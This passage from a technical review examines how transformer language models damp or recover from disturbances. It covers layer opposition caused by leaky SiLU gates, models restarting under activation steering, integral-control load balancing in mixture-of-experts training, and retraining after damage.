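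Hahami and colleagues also added a vector to one of ten sentences and tested whether the model could name the right one. The model was up to 88 percent accurate when they added the vector in an early layer, but no better than chance, which is 10 percent, from about layer 11 onwards. They attribute this partly to the decay and partly to late additions leaving the model too few layers to work out an answer. The second explanation fits the result better. Decay is a poor explanation because a vector added at layer 20 passes through fewer shrinking layers than one added at layer 2.

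### Shrinkage without a reference value

A disturbance can seem to fade because the stream around it grows. Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B get larger over the layers. Suppose the undisturbed stream has length 10 and someone adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams is then 0.89, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. If later layers lengthen the stream to 40 and leave the added vector alone, the cosine rises to 0.99. The added vector is still there at full length, but it has less influence because normalisation divides the stream by a larger number before each layer reads it.

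Hahami and colleagues report a rising cosine of this kind, which alone is weak evidence of recovery. Their other measurement is more informative because it does not divide by the stream's length. If the amount along the added vector falls, later layers must have subtracted some of it. But part of the disturbance may survive in other directions. If later layers rotate a disturbance of length 1 by 60 degrees, only 0.5 of it points along the original vector, but its total length is still 1.

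Real decay doesn't require a reference value either. If every layer removes 20 percent of whatever lies along some direction, then a deviation $\delta$ in that direction shrinks to

$$\delta_{l+5} = 0.8^5\,\delta_l \approx 0.33\,\delta_l$$

after five layers. Say the undisturbed stream has 10 units along this direction and the disturbed one has 15. Five layers later they have 3.3 and 4.9, so the gap has fallen from 5 to 1.6. The two runs have converged although no layer stored the normal value, and the normal value has shrunk by the same proportion. As with the leaky stock, the curve alone can't show whether a proportional controller is at work.

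Layers also expand some directions. In a follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in three language models. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that maps a small change in the layer's input to the resulting change in its output. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, most modes (patterns of change that the layer stretches, shrinks or rotates) contracted, but 17 to 30 percent expanded.

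They then multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to see how a small change at the start affects the end. The changes that reached the end were concentrated in about 7 of the 4,096 directions. In OLMo 3 7B, another open model, this number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it, so the concentration comes largely from training. Concentration doesn't show that the network recovers from a disturbance, because a matrix that multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves another unchanged scores about 1.06 directions on their measure, although it shrinks neither. A small disturbance may therefore fade or grow, depending on its direction.

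### Adjacent layers that write against each other

Layers also oppose each other in undisturbed networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined each layer's attention and MLP outputs to get its total write to the stream. They then measured the cosine similarity between the writes of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers wrote partly against each other, with a reported average cosine of about −0.2. The writes of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

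If two adjacent writes have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Most of the second write points in other directions, so layers do far more than cancel earlier writes. Still, the opposition is too strong to be due to chance. For random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, a cosine below −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. When Patrawala and colleagues paired real writes from different tokens, the average cosine was close to zero.

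The average opposition may be weaker than −0.2. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, ran the released code on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and did find opposition, but it averaged −0.123 over the middle layers, where the effect is concentrated. Only the strongest pair reached −0.212.

Training produces this pattern. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition 5 percent of the way through pretraining, but by 21 percent the opposition had appeared in the middle layers, and it then strengthened. In trained models it was more common at numbers, dates and line breaks than at words such as "sustainability", and slightly more common later in a text. They suggest it helps with tokens whose meaning depends on context. The MLPs seem mainly responsible, since their outputs opposed the preceding MLP and attention outputs, while attention outputs tended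 to align with each other.

To test whether the next layer responds to the previous one, the researchers changed the strength of the previous layer's write in the next layer's input. The opposition changed almost linearly with the strength of the write, increasing when they doubled it and decreasing when they weakened it. When they removed the write, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing write. Someone ablating the previous layer would have counted this as compensation. The opposition levelled off when they added more than twice the original write, so the response is linear only over a limited range.

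### Correction of particular features

The next layer might shrink everything the previous one wrote, or remove some parts and keep others. Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian $J$ of the next layer's write to distinguish these possibilities. If a small change $\Delta$ enters the layer, the layer's response along $\Delta$ depends on

$$\Delta^\top J\,\Delta = \Delta^\top \tfrac{1}{2}(J+J^\top)\,\Delta$$

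The symmetric matrix on the right has perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. A change of size 1 along an eigenvector comes out of the layer with size $1+\lambda$ along the same direction. The layer cancels the change if $\lambda = -1$, leaves it alone if $\lambda = 0$, and enlarges it by half if $\lambda = 0.5$.

About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues in Llama 3.1 8B were negative. For each pair of layers, Patrawala and colleagues selected the fifty eigenvectors that carried most of the previous layer's write. Their eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5 where the two layers opposed each other, and peaked near 0 where they did not. The researchers concluded that the correction is selective, because there would be only one cluster if the next layer shrank every part of the write equally.

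Patrawala and colleagues propose a "propose-and-reject" explanation, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the end of the number 1,808,202, for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove "hundred" and "thousand". The second layer would then resemble a controller, because it would check each feature against the context. They say that they did not test this explanation.

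Patrawala and colleagues doubt that normalisation alone explains the opposition, though it would be a simpler explanation. Normalisation removes the stream's length from what a layer reads, so a layer might write too much to ensure that its output has an effect, and the next layer might trim the excess. But the opposition also appears in Gemma 2, which normalises both what a layer reads and what it writes, and in OLMo 2, which normalises only what it writes.

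### Splitting the opposition into three parts

Dam and Gopalakrishnan investigated what in the next layer produces the opposition. They take the previous layer's write $v$ and run the next MLP twice, once on its normal input and once with $v$ subtracted. In units of the length of $v$, the amount that the next layer writes along $v$ is

$$A + C - D$$

- $A$ is what the attention heads write along $v$.
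- $C$, the co-writing, is what the MLP writes along $v$ when $v$ is missing from its input.
- $D$, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along $v$ because $v$ is present.

The layers oppose each other when $D$ is larger than $A + C$. The table gives averages over middle layers for some of the sixteen models in the comparison. The last column is the average cosine between adjacent writes.

| Model | $A$ | $C$ | $D$ | $A+C-D$ | Cosine |
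|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 | −0.222 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 | −0.189 | −0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 | −0.127 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 | −0.035 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 | +0.076 | +0.031 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 | −0.155 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | +0.178 | +0.148 |

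In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP writes 0.275 along $v$ when $v$ is missing and −0.222 when it is present. Removing the previous layer's write therefore raises the next MLP's write along $v$ by 0.497, which replaces about half of what was removed. The same arithmetic explains the change of sign when Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's write.

The comparison depends on how the data are processed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan ignored the first token, set the five dimensions with the largest values to zero and subtracted each layer's average write. Phi-3-mini's cosine is −0.052 with these adjustments and +0.083 without them. The positive value is consistent with the report that Phi models are an exception. In Mistral-7B, which belongs to one of the five families with opposition, the cosine is barely negative either way.

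Damping changes much more over training than the other two terms. In OLMo-1B, damping rose from 0.004 to 0.304 between 2 billion and 3 trillion training tokens, while co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175. The cosine between adjacent writes turned negative between 33 and 64 billion tokens.

### Why a closed gate still passes a signal

Most of the damping comes from a small feature of the activation function, the curve that determines how strongly a neuron responds. In many recent models, each MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the stream. If $z$ is the normalised stream, the neuron writes

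$$\phi(g\cdot z)\,(u\cdot z)\,d$$

where $g$, $u$ and $d$ are its gate, input and output weights and $\phi$ is the activation function. The gate is open when $g \cdot z$ is positive and closed otherwise. With the older function ReLU, a closed gate passes exactly nothing. SiLU and GELU, the functions in most of these models, dip slightly below zero instead. SiLU is

$$\phi(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

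which gives 1.76 at $t = 2$, −0.27 at $t = -1$ and −0.03 at $t = -5$. Its lowest value is −0.278, and GELU's is −0.170.

If a neuron writes in the same direction as it reads, $u$ and $d$ are the same unit vector. The table shows the neuron's effect on the stream along that direction, ignoring normalisation.

| Activation and gate value | Stream before | Neuron writes | Stream after |
|---|---|---|---|
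| SiLU, open, $t = 2$ | 1 | +1.76 | 2.76 |
| SiLU, closed, $t = -1$ | 1 | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| SiLU, closed, $t = -1$ | −1 | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| ReLU, closed, $t = -1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A closed SiLU gate therefore makes this neuron shrink whatever it reads, whether positive or negative. The neuron pushes the value toward zero, not toward what is normal for the text, so it shrinks normal content just as it shrinks a disturbance.

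Dam and Gopalakrishnan call a neuron "strengthening" if its input and output weights roughly align. In the middle layers of their ten gated models, 53 to 91 percent of neurons are strengthening, and 62 to 83 percent of gates are closed at a typical token. Closed gates still pass small negative signals, which add up. On average over random directions, the MLP in a middle layer removes 15 to 46 percent of what lies along a direction. Strengthening neurons with closed gates supply 71 to 140 percent of the damping of the previous write, a share that can exceed 100 percent because neurons with open gates partly offset them.

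In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Hahami and colleagues saw added vectors decay, the average loss is 25.5 percent per MLP. After five such losses in a row, 23 percent would remain. Repeated losses could therefore produce an exponential decay in this model, but neither study tested whether they explain the decay that Hahami and colleagues saw.

The leak may also explain part of the co-writing, which can look like redundancy. Suppose the stream has 10 units along a direction and two successive layers each remove a fifth of what they read. The first layer writes −2. If that write is removed from the second layer's input, the second layer reads 10 and also writes −2. The two writes are identical because both layers shrink the same older content, not because they supply the same feature twice. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, strengthening neurons with closed gates supply 0.174 of the 0.208 units of co-writing,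 consistent with this interpretation.

Patrawala and colleagues took the concentration in adjacent layers as support for propose-and-reject. But in gated models, the MLP two layers after a write still damps it at 90 to 95 percent of the rate of the MLP one layer after. By then the intervening layer has usually removed part of the write, and attention heads have added more in the same direction. These changes, together with the slightly weaker damping, bring the average cosine two layers apart close to zero.

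### Comparing the previous write with other directions

If the next MLP specifically corrected the previous layer's write, it would damp that write more than other vectors. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by comparing that write with the same layer's write at a different token and with a random direction. The table gives the fraction of a small change the MLP removes along each direction.

| Model | Previous write | Same layer's write at another token | Random direction |
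|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.263 | 0.289 | 0.255 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.329 | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.181 | 0.205 | 0.184 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.178 | 0.180 | 0.148 |

In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the other token's write at least as much as the token's own. In most models, it damped the random direction, which no layer wrote, nearly as much. The next layer can therefore damp what the previous layer wrote without detecting what it was.

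Dam and Gopalakrishnan also repeated the eigenvalue analysis on the same model, text and kind of layer pairs. The two clusters were there, but they also appeared for another token's write:

| Direction | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Response of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous write | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| Same layer's write at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
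| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

Patrawala and colleagues had compared pairs of layers that opposed each other with pairs that did not. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that in the non-opposing pairs, the layer's response was weaker for all three directions, at about −0.13. Choosing pairs by their cosine therefore selects tokens at which the layer strongly shrinks almost everything, so the contrast between the groups is not evidence that the layer targets the previous write.

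These results seriously weaken the argument for propose-and-reject, but they don't refute it. A layer that removed features unsuited to the context should damp another token's write more than the token's own, because features written for a different word are less likely to fit. The difference in the first table has this sign, but it is small, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the random direction accounts for almost all of the damping. If context determines what the MLP removes, it changes the average only modestly.

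The eigenvalues offer another possible sign of selectivity. The share in directions that the layer enlarges is 29 percent for the token's own write and 16 percent for another token's write. The token's own write also has the larger share in the other models compared. Dam and Gopalakrishnan emphasise that the overall pattern is similar, but the difference is compatible with the next layer reinforcing features that fit the context while shrinking most others.

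An average over whole writes can't show whether a layer removes features selectively, because the layer might remove one feature, keep another and still damp their sum as much as it would damp a random vector. Dam and Gopalakrishnan acknowledge that they didn't test individual features. A direct test would add the same feature at tokens where it fits and at tokens where it doesn't. Under propose-and-reject, damping should be much stronger where the feature doesn't fit, whereas a general leak should produce little difference. Other components do suppress particular signals, as head 10.7 of GPT-2 small does with names, but the opposition between adjacent layers is poor evidence of selective suppression.

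### Retraining a model without the leak

To test whether the leak causes the opposition, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a further 249 million tokens while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. They multiplied that part by a factor that fell from 1 to 0 between 13 and 131 million tokens and then stayed at 0. A control model started from the same weights and was trained on the same text, but kept its activation function. They repeated the experiment with three different orders of the training text and got nearly identical results.

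| Measure | Before | Control | Negative part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between adjacent writes | −0.184 | −0.170 | +0.021 |
| Damping of the previous write | 0.336 | 0.320 | −0.002 |
| Co-writing | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.082 |

The opposition disappeared only in the model that lost the leak. Extra training alone left it almost unchanged, so this is much stronger evidence than a correlation across models. The model without the leak also did not rebuild the damping through its open neurons in the time available.

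The altered model predicted text less well, with a loss of 2.888 nats per token compared with 2.723 for the control. The difference of 0.165 raises perplexity by about 18 percent. In a single run with Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine similarly rose from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181 in the control, but the increase in loss was larger, at 0.341 nats.

The damping depends on which activations are missing, not only on how well the model works. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this with a milder change that needs no training. They set the smallest half of the gate activations to zero, most of which came from closed gates. In the ten gated models, this lowered the damping to between 74 and 89 percent of its normal value. When they instead zeroed enough open gates to cause the same loss, the damping stayed between 98 and 102 percent.

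### Models without gates

Closed gates can't explain damping in models without gates, such as Pythia-160M. It damps the previous write by 0.361, and its adjacent layers oppose each other. The damping comes from active neurons whose output weights point against their input weights, so they subtract what they read. OPT-1.3B also has no gates, but it does not damp the previous write.

In GPT-2 small, active neurons also damp the previous layer's write by 0.141, but attention and co-writing outweigh the damping, so adjacent layers reinforce each other on average. This matters because much of the evidence on backup heads comes from GPT-2 small. Damping may restore a little of what an ablated head wrote, but it comes from MLPs, so it doesn't explain why later attention heads begin to copy the right name.

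Training may be able to produce similar damping through either open neurons or closed gates. When the opposition first appeared in OLMo-1B, which has gates, most of the average damping came from open neurons that subtract what they read. Later, most of it came from closed gates. Dam and Gopalakrishnan don't know whether a larger gated model trained without the leak from the start would fully develop damping through open neurons.

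### Directions that the next layer amplifies

Directions vary widely around the average loss of 15 to 46 percent. In the ten gated models, MLPs in the middle layers shrank 62 to 78 percent of the directions that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined and amplified the rest. Five percent of directions grew by at least a third, while another 5 percent shrank by at least 77 percent. A researcher therefore cannot predict from the average whether a particular concept vector, or the signal of a particular head, will fade.

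The average also varies between models. In gpt-oss-20b, a newer open model from OpenAI with a modified SiLU, removing the previous write hardly changed what the next MLP wrote along that direction. Adjacent layers reinforced each other, with a cosine of +0.187. The other models in the study have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

### Whether damping helps the model

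The loss may have been higher after retraining because the rest of the network had already adapted to the leak, not because damping is useful. Removing the leak would probably have hurt performance even if a network without it could have learned to do as well. The difference from the control was still narrowing when training stopped.

Training from scratch is a fairer comparison. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small models with 51 million parameters on a billion tokens, with and without the negative part of the activation function. The models without it had 32 percent as much damping but nearly the same loss, 3.439 compared with 3.441. With two training runs per version, the experiment could not have detected a loss difference below about 0.01, roughly the benefit that earlier work found for SiLU over ReLU in gated networks. The small models also never developed opposition between adjacent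 layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether that opposition helps larger models.

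## Feedback through generated text and through training

Text generation and training both contain feedback loops, but a single forward pass does not. During generation, the same weights run again on text that includes their own earlier output. During training, errors in the output change the weights, which then produce the next output. In both cases, the system can respond to the effect of an earlier correction.

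### Steering as a lasting disturbance

Activation steering pushes a model towards a topic or behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. If the vector is added at every token, the disturbance persists however the model responds. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* to test whether models could return to a question while still being steered away from it.

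The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of separate features called latents. Many latents respond to a recognisable topic. In one trial, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards a latent for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The new explanation still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

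The study used 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. For each latent, the researchers looked for a steering strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, then scored each attempt. A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

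Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8 percent of 4,877 steered responses. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each recovered in less than 1 percent. The largest model did best, but the models also differ in architecture and training, so size may not be the reason. The smaller models may also have returned to the question without announcing it, which the scoring would have missed. The researchers tried a second judge that looked for these unannounced recoveries, but it gave high scores to many responses in which a human reader saw little improvement.

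| Condition | Responses with a restart | Responses that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Same, with vectors made from Wikipedia topics | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Same, with 26 selected latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Same, with random latents removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Same, with a prompt to watch for going off-topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

None of the 7,892 responses in the first row contained a restart, so the steering must have caused the restarts. The Wikipedia vectors, which did not come from an autoencoder, gave a similar recovery rate, although that test had only 278 responses.

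When the model did restart, its second attempt scored higher than its first only about half the time. Apart from ties, the same would happen if second attempts were no better on average. The success rate is therefore weak evidence that restarting corrects the problem while the steering is still on.

Restarts were also most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering hardly took the model off-topic, and strong steering reduced its output to repetition. A proportional controller would respond more strongly as the deviation grew, up to a limit, but strong enough steering also damages the model's ability to correct the deviation.

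### The text is enough to trigger a restart

The model might restart because it detects the steering in its own activations, or because it reads the off-topic text it has just written. To separate these possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the openings of steered, off-topic answers as the start of its own answer, a technique called prefilling. The unsteered model computed its activations afresh from this text, so the steering could affect it only through the copied words.

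The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 percent of its restarts led to a better answer. With steering throughout, the model restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases on the same questions, and about half of those restarts led to a better answer. This restart rate is below the overall 7.4 percent because the comparison excluded questions on which the model had restarted early. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. Steering makes restarts rarer and less successful, whereas we would expect the opposite if the steering vector itself triggered restarts.

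In a second experiment, the researchers scored the relevance of the text after the restart in 447 episodes of recovery, with steering still applied. They used a different scale from the main study. Text written with no helpful opening scored 8.7, text that followed an on-topic opening of matched length scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues call the rest sustained resistance, and suggest that the wording of the restart may help or that restarting may activate other mechanisms.

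Selection could also explain part of the difference. In the study, an episode counts as recovery if the later attempt scored higher than the first. If the 447 episodes met that definition, the researchers selected the text after the restart for scoring higher, but did not select the text after the matched openings in this way. A fairer test would cut each response just after the restart phrase, generate several new continuations under steering and score them all. If these still scored much better than continuations of matched on-topic text, the restart itself would be helping.

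### The 26 latents

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the parts of Llama-3.3-70B involved in restarting. They paired each question with its own answer and with an answer to another question, then searched for latents whose activity differed between the two. Removing the 26 latents they found lowered the share of responses with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 percent. First attempts scored about the same as before, so the removal had not simply made the model worse. Removing random latents with similar activity did not reduce restarts.

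Most restarts still occurred after the removal, so these latents are at most part of the mechanism. The evidence from new questions is also weak. On 20 questions not used in the search, removing all 26 latents lowered the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, or from about 12 responses to 9. The paper describes the reductions in this test as 30 to 45 percent, but its figures give a 24 percent reduction for all 26 latents.

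Eighteen of the 26 latents were more active when the answer didn't fit the question, as sensors for off-topic text should be, though for some the difference was slight. The other eight were more active when the answer did fit. Removing either group alone reduced recoveries. Several of the automatically generated labels refer to document structure or transitions between ideas, and McKenzie and colleagues don't go as far as calling the set a monitoring circuit.

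The latents were 4.4 times as active during off-topic text as in responses that needed no correction, and still 2.1 times as active after the restart. This lasting activity could come from an integral controller, whose correction has to continue for as long as the disturbance does. It could also come from latents that merely respond to the effects of the steering vector, which is still present after the restart.

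### Prompting and fine-tuning

Telling the model to return to the question whenever it drifted off-topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4 to 31.7 percent. About half of the restarts helped with or without the instruction. The instruction might have made the model check its text more often, or it might only have made restart phrases more likely.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples, each containing an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt at the answer. They calculated the training loss only from the admission onwards, so that the model would not learn to go off-topic. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. The experiment used one small model and one training recipe. Steering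 the model during training might have taught it to counter the steering, but the experiment did not test this.

### Monitor or habit

A restart has most of the parts of a control structure. The regulated variable is the topic of the text, the reference is the question, and the action is the restart phrase. The reference changes with each prompt, as it must in the name task, and later forward passes take the result of the action as input. However, this loop runs through the text, and given the prefilling experiment, explaining it doesn't require a monitor of the model's activations.

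It is less clear whether the model compares the text with the question. It may instead have learned that an apology often follows certain kinds of text, such as a sudden change of subject. One could test this by keeping the off-topic opening but changing the question to one that the opening answers. The model should then stop restarting if it compares the two, but not if it reacts to the text alone. The search for the 26 latents used a similar contrast, but it measured activations rather than restarts.

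Both explanations are compatible with a useful feedback loop, since a habit can correct errors if it occurs at the right times. But the loop is weak, because even in the best model it missed most off-topic answers. It also did not remove the steering, as the drop in success from 95 to about 50 percent shows. The experiments disturbed the model by adding a signal, whereas an ablation that removes information needed for the answer could leave a model able to detect its mistake but unable to correct it.

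### A load controller with a known design

Engineers designed the clearest example of control in a language model. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Without intervention, experts that receive more tokens early on learn faster and are sent even more, while the others get little training.

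The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective that penalises uneven use. It also changes the router's weights in ways that can interfere with learning to predict text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, instead gave each expert $i$ a bias $b_i$ that is added to its score when the router makes its selection. After every training batch, the bias changes according to

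$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tokens the expert received, $\bar c$ is the average over all experts and $u$ is the step size, usually 0.001. Suppose four experts receive 160, 100, 80 and 60 tokens. The average is 100, so the first bias falls by 0.001, the second stays the same and the other two rise by 0.001. After 50 batches with the same pattern, the fourth expert has gained 0.1 on the first, and more of the tokens with close scores will go to it.

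In this controller, the token count is the sensor, the average load is the reference, and the bias is both the actuator and the memory of past errors. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the original scores still determine how much each one contributes. The rule uses counts from earlier batches because counts from the current text would let later tokens influence the processing of earlier ones.

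In a model with 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert received on average 4 percent more than an equal share of tokens under this rule, compared with 52 percent more under an auxiliary loss. Perplexity was also slightly lower, at 7.92 compared with 7.97. In a smaller model, a step size of 0.0001 corrected the imbalance too slowly at the start of training, and a step size of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later.

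### How the controller handles a change of data

Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, show that the rule is a form of integral control. The bias is the running total of past errors, except that it counts only their signs. This makes a difference when the errors are uneven. If an expert receives 30 tokens too many in half of the batches and 10 too few in the rest, its steps cancel and the bias stops drifting, even though the expert still averages 10 tokens too many. Hou and Yurtsever therefore add up the errors themselves:

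$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + K\,\frac{\bar c - c_i}{\bar c}$$

With this version, the bias keeps falling until the average excess is gone.

Hou and Yurtsever also argue that the auxiliary loss behaves like a proportional controller. It leaves some imbalance, which shrinks as the penalty gets stronger but doesn't disappear. Each correction is independent of earlier ones, but the corrections accumulate in the router's weights, so the update rule alone doesn't settle which kind of controller it is. Hou and Yurtsever classify it by the imbalance that remains once the system has settled, which also distinguishes the two kinds of controller in the leaky-stock example.

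To create a lasting disturbance, they trained small models on one mixture of text and switched to code halfway through. The table gives the results for models with 64 experts per layer that started on books. Excess load is how far the busiest expert exceeds its fair share, averaged over the last 2,000 steps.

| Balancing method | Excess load | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 608% | 3.30 |
| Auxiliary loss | 127% | 3.29 |
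| Integral control, sign only | 80% | 3.31 |
| Integral control, full error | 40% | 3.30 |

With the full-error rule, the imbalance rose briefly after the switch and then fell. The biases had adapted closely to the old text, so they were wrong for the new text until enough new errors accumulated. Some imbalance remained because tokens differ from batch to batch, and a controller that acts one batch late can't remove that variation.

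A controller can balance the load across experts well without preserving what the model has learned. When Hou and Yurtsever trained an existing model further on code, both integral rules balanced the experts much better than the auxiliary loss did, but the model forgot more of its earlier training. In one comparison, perplexity on the earlier text was 6.28 with either integral rule and 6.07 with the auxiliary loss or no balancing. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the controller sent code to experts that specialised in other subjects, overwriting some of what those experts had learned. This resembles the case of the neurons that returned to their calcium target but lost their firing pattern.

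Researchers disagree about whether a controller should also respond to how fast the error changes. Hou and Yurtsever argue that such a derivative term mostly passes random variation into the biases. In *ID Balancing*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add one that acts only when an imbalance is growing. They report that it reduces early overload, but their summary figures show little benefit. In a model that chooses 3 of 768 experts, the most overloaded expert at any point in training exceeded its fair share by 15.33 times that share with the derivative term and by 14.96 times without it. The sign-only rule reached 211 times, so most of the improvement over it came from using the full error.

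### After the controller stops

The balancing rule runs only during training. The finished model keeps the final biases as constants, so they still influence which experts the router chooses but no longer respond to the load.

Jin and colleagues tested freezing the biases while training continues on new data, which they say is DeepSeek's practice at that stage. In a model that chooses 10 of 768 experts, the frozen biases, which earlier control had produced, could not correct a new imbalance, and the busiest expert's load continued to exceed its fair share by 6 to 7 times that share. With a very weak version of the controller still running, the excess fell from about 6 to 1.4 times the fair share, and the loss stayed within 0.001 of the frozen model's during the second half of the run. At full strength, the controller made the loss worse.

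This controller would also fail to detect many ablations, even during training. If a researcher replaced an expert's output with zeros, the router would keep sending it tokens, and the token count would look normal at first because the sensor measures how often an expert is used, not the quality of its output. If the researcher instead prevented the router from choosing that expert, the next-best expert for each token would replace it immediately, with no change in the biases. That substitution depends on the other experts' abilities, and therefore on redundancy or degeneracy. A model can thus contain a real controller that plays no part in its recovery from ablation.

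### A homeostatic module for computing time

Some researchers have tried to build homeostasis into the network itself. In *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?*, Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) used small transformers of about 5 million parameters that can run one block up to 24 times before answering, which creates a loop within the processing of a single input. At each repetition, a separate module receives signals from the parts of the network and adjusts the stopping threshold, the strength of the repeated block and access to a working memory. The module's state tends to return to a learned resting value.

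The researchers described this state with equations from physics, such as those for damped waves and diffusion. The choice of equation made no difference to accuracy on a task of tracking how five objects are rearranged. One group of equations did help the network allocate its computing time on unfamiliar problems, but in the second set of tests this benefit was clear in only one of two families of problems. An ordinary learned module with the same connections did just as well in that family and slightly better in the other.

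Arrabal-Campos and colleagues therefore claim an advantage in certifiability rather than performance. They can calculate whether the module's update rule is stable and check this while the network runs. But the certificate covers only the update rule, and the module also receives signals from a transformer that responds to its adjustments. Two components that are stable separately can be unstable when connected in a loop. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the network will recover from damage, because the module regulates how much the network computes, not what answer it gives.

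### Why dropout rewards spare parts

Some training methods push a language model to develop backups that nobody designed. Dropout turns off random units during training, and layer dropping does the same to whole layers. In both cases, the gradient favours weights that still produce good answers when parts of the network are missing.

Suppose the correct output is 1, the loss is the squared error, and each part contributes nothing half of the time, independently of the others. The table compares three arrangements, each with the best possible weights.

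| Arrangement | What the parts write | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two copies whose outputs add | 2/3 each | 1/3 |
| One part and a later backup | 1, with the backup writing 1 only if the first part is silent | 1/4 |

Without silencing, all three arrangements could reach a loss of zero, so training would not favor spare parts. With silencing, two copies do better than one part, and a backup that responds when the other part is silenced does better still. The backup arrangement fails only when both parts are silent, whereas the two copies also write too much when both are active and too little when only one is.

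Dropout can therefore reward redundancy and, under some conditions, a response that looks like control. A backup that responds to the loss of another part has to come later in the network than that part and be able to detect that it is missing. Where training can't easily produce such a backup, ordinary copies are the simpler solution.

In real networks, the effect of layer dropping and dropout during training seems modest or hard to isolate. Layer dropping made Veit and colleagues' image classifier only slightly more robust, and dropout is only one possible reason why GPT-2 models tolerate losing a layer better than Pythia models do. Neither method is necessary for self-repair, since McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without them.

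### Retraining after damage

Training can also restore a function after damage. In 2019, Meyes and colleagues extended their experiment on the VGG-19 image classifier by repeatedly removing a random quarter of one layer's filters and retraining after each removal. Each random selection could include filters already removed, so the damage accumulated gradually. With about 80 percent of the filters missing, retraining still brought top-five accuracy back to within 4 percentage points of the original.

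The researchers froze the layers before the damaged one, so the recovery came from changes in the remaining filters and the layers after them. When they removed a quarter of the filters in separate copies of the network, the initial loss of accuracy varied by up to 30 points, but every copy recovered to nearly the same level. The initial loss was therefore a poor predictor of how much the network could relearn.

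This experiment shows that a small part of a layer can learn to support most of the original performance. It doesn't show that the missing information was already present elsewhere, because retraining on labelled images could have taught the network the same distinctions again. One could test this by comparing retraining on the original task with retraining on data that contains no examples of the damaged function. Recovery in the second case would suggest that the function had survived in some form.

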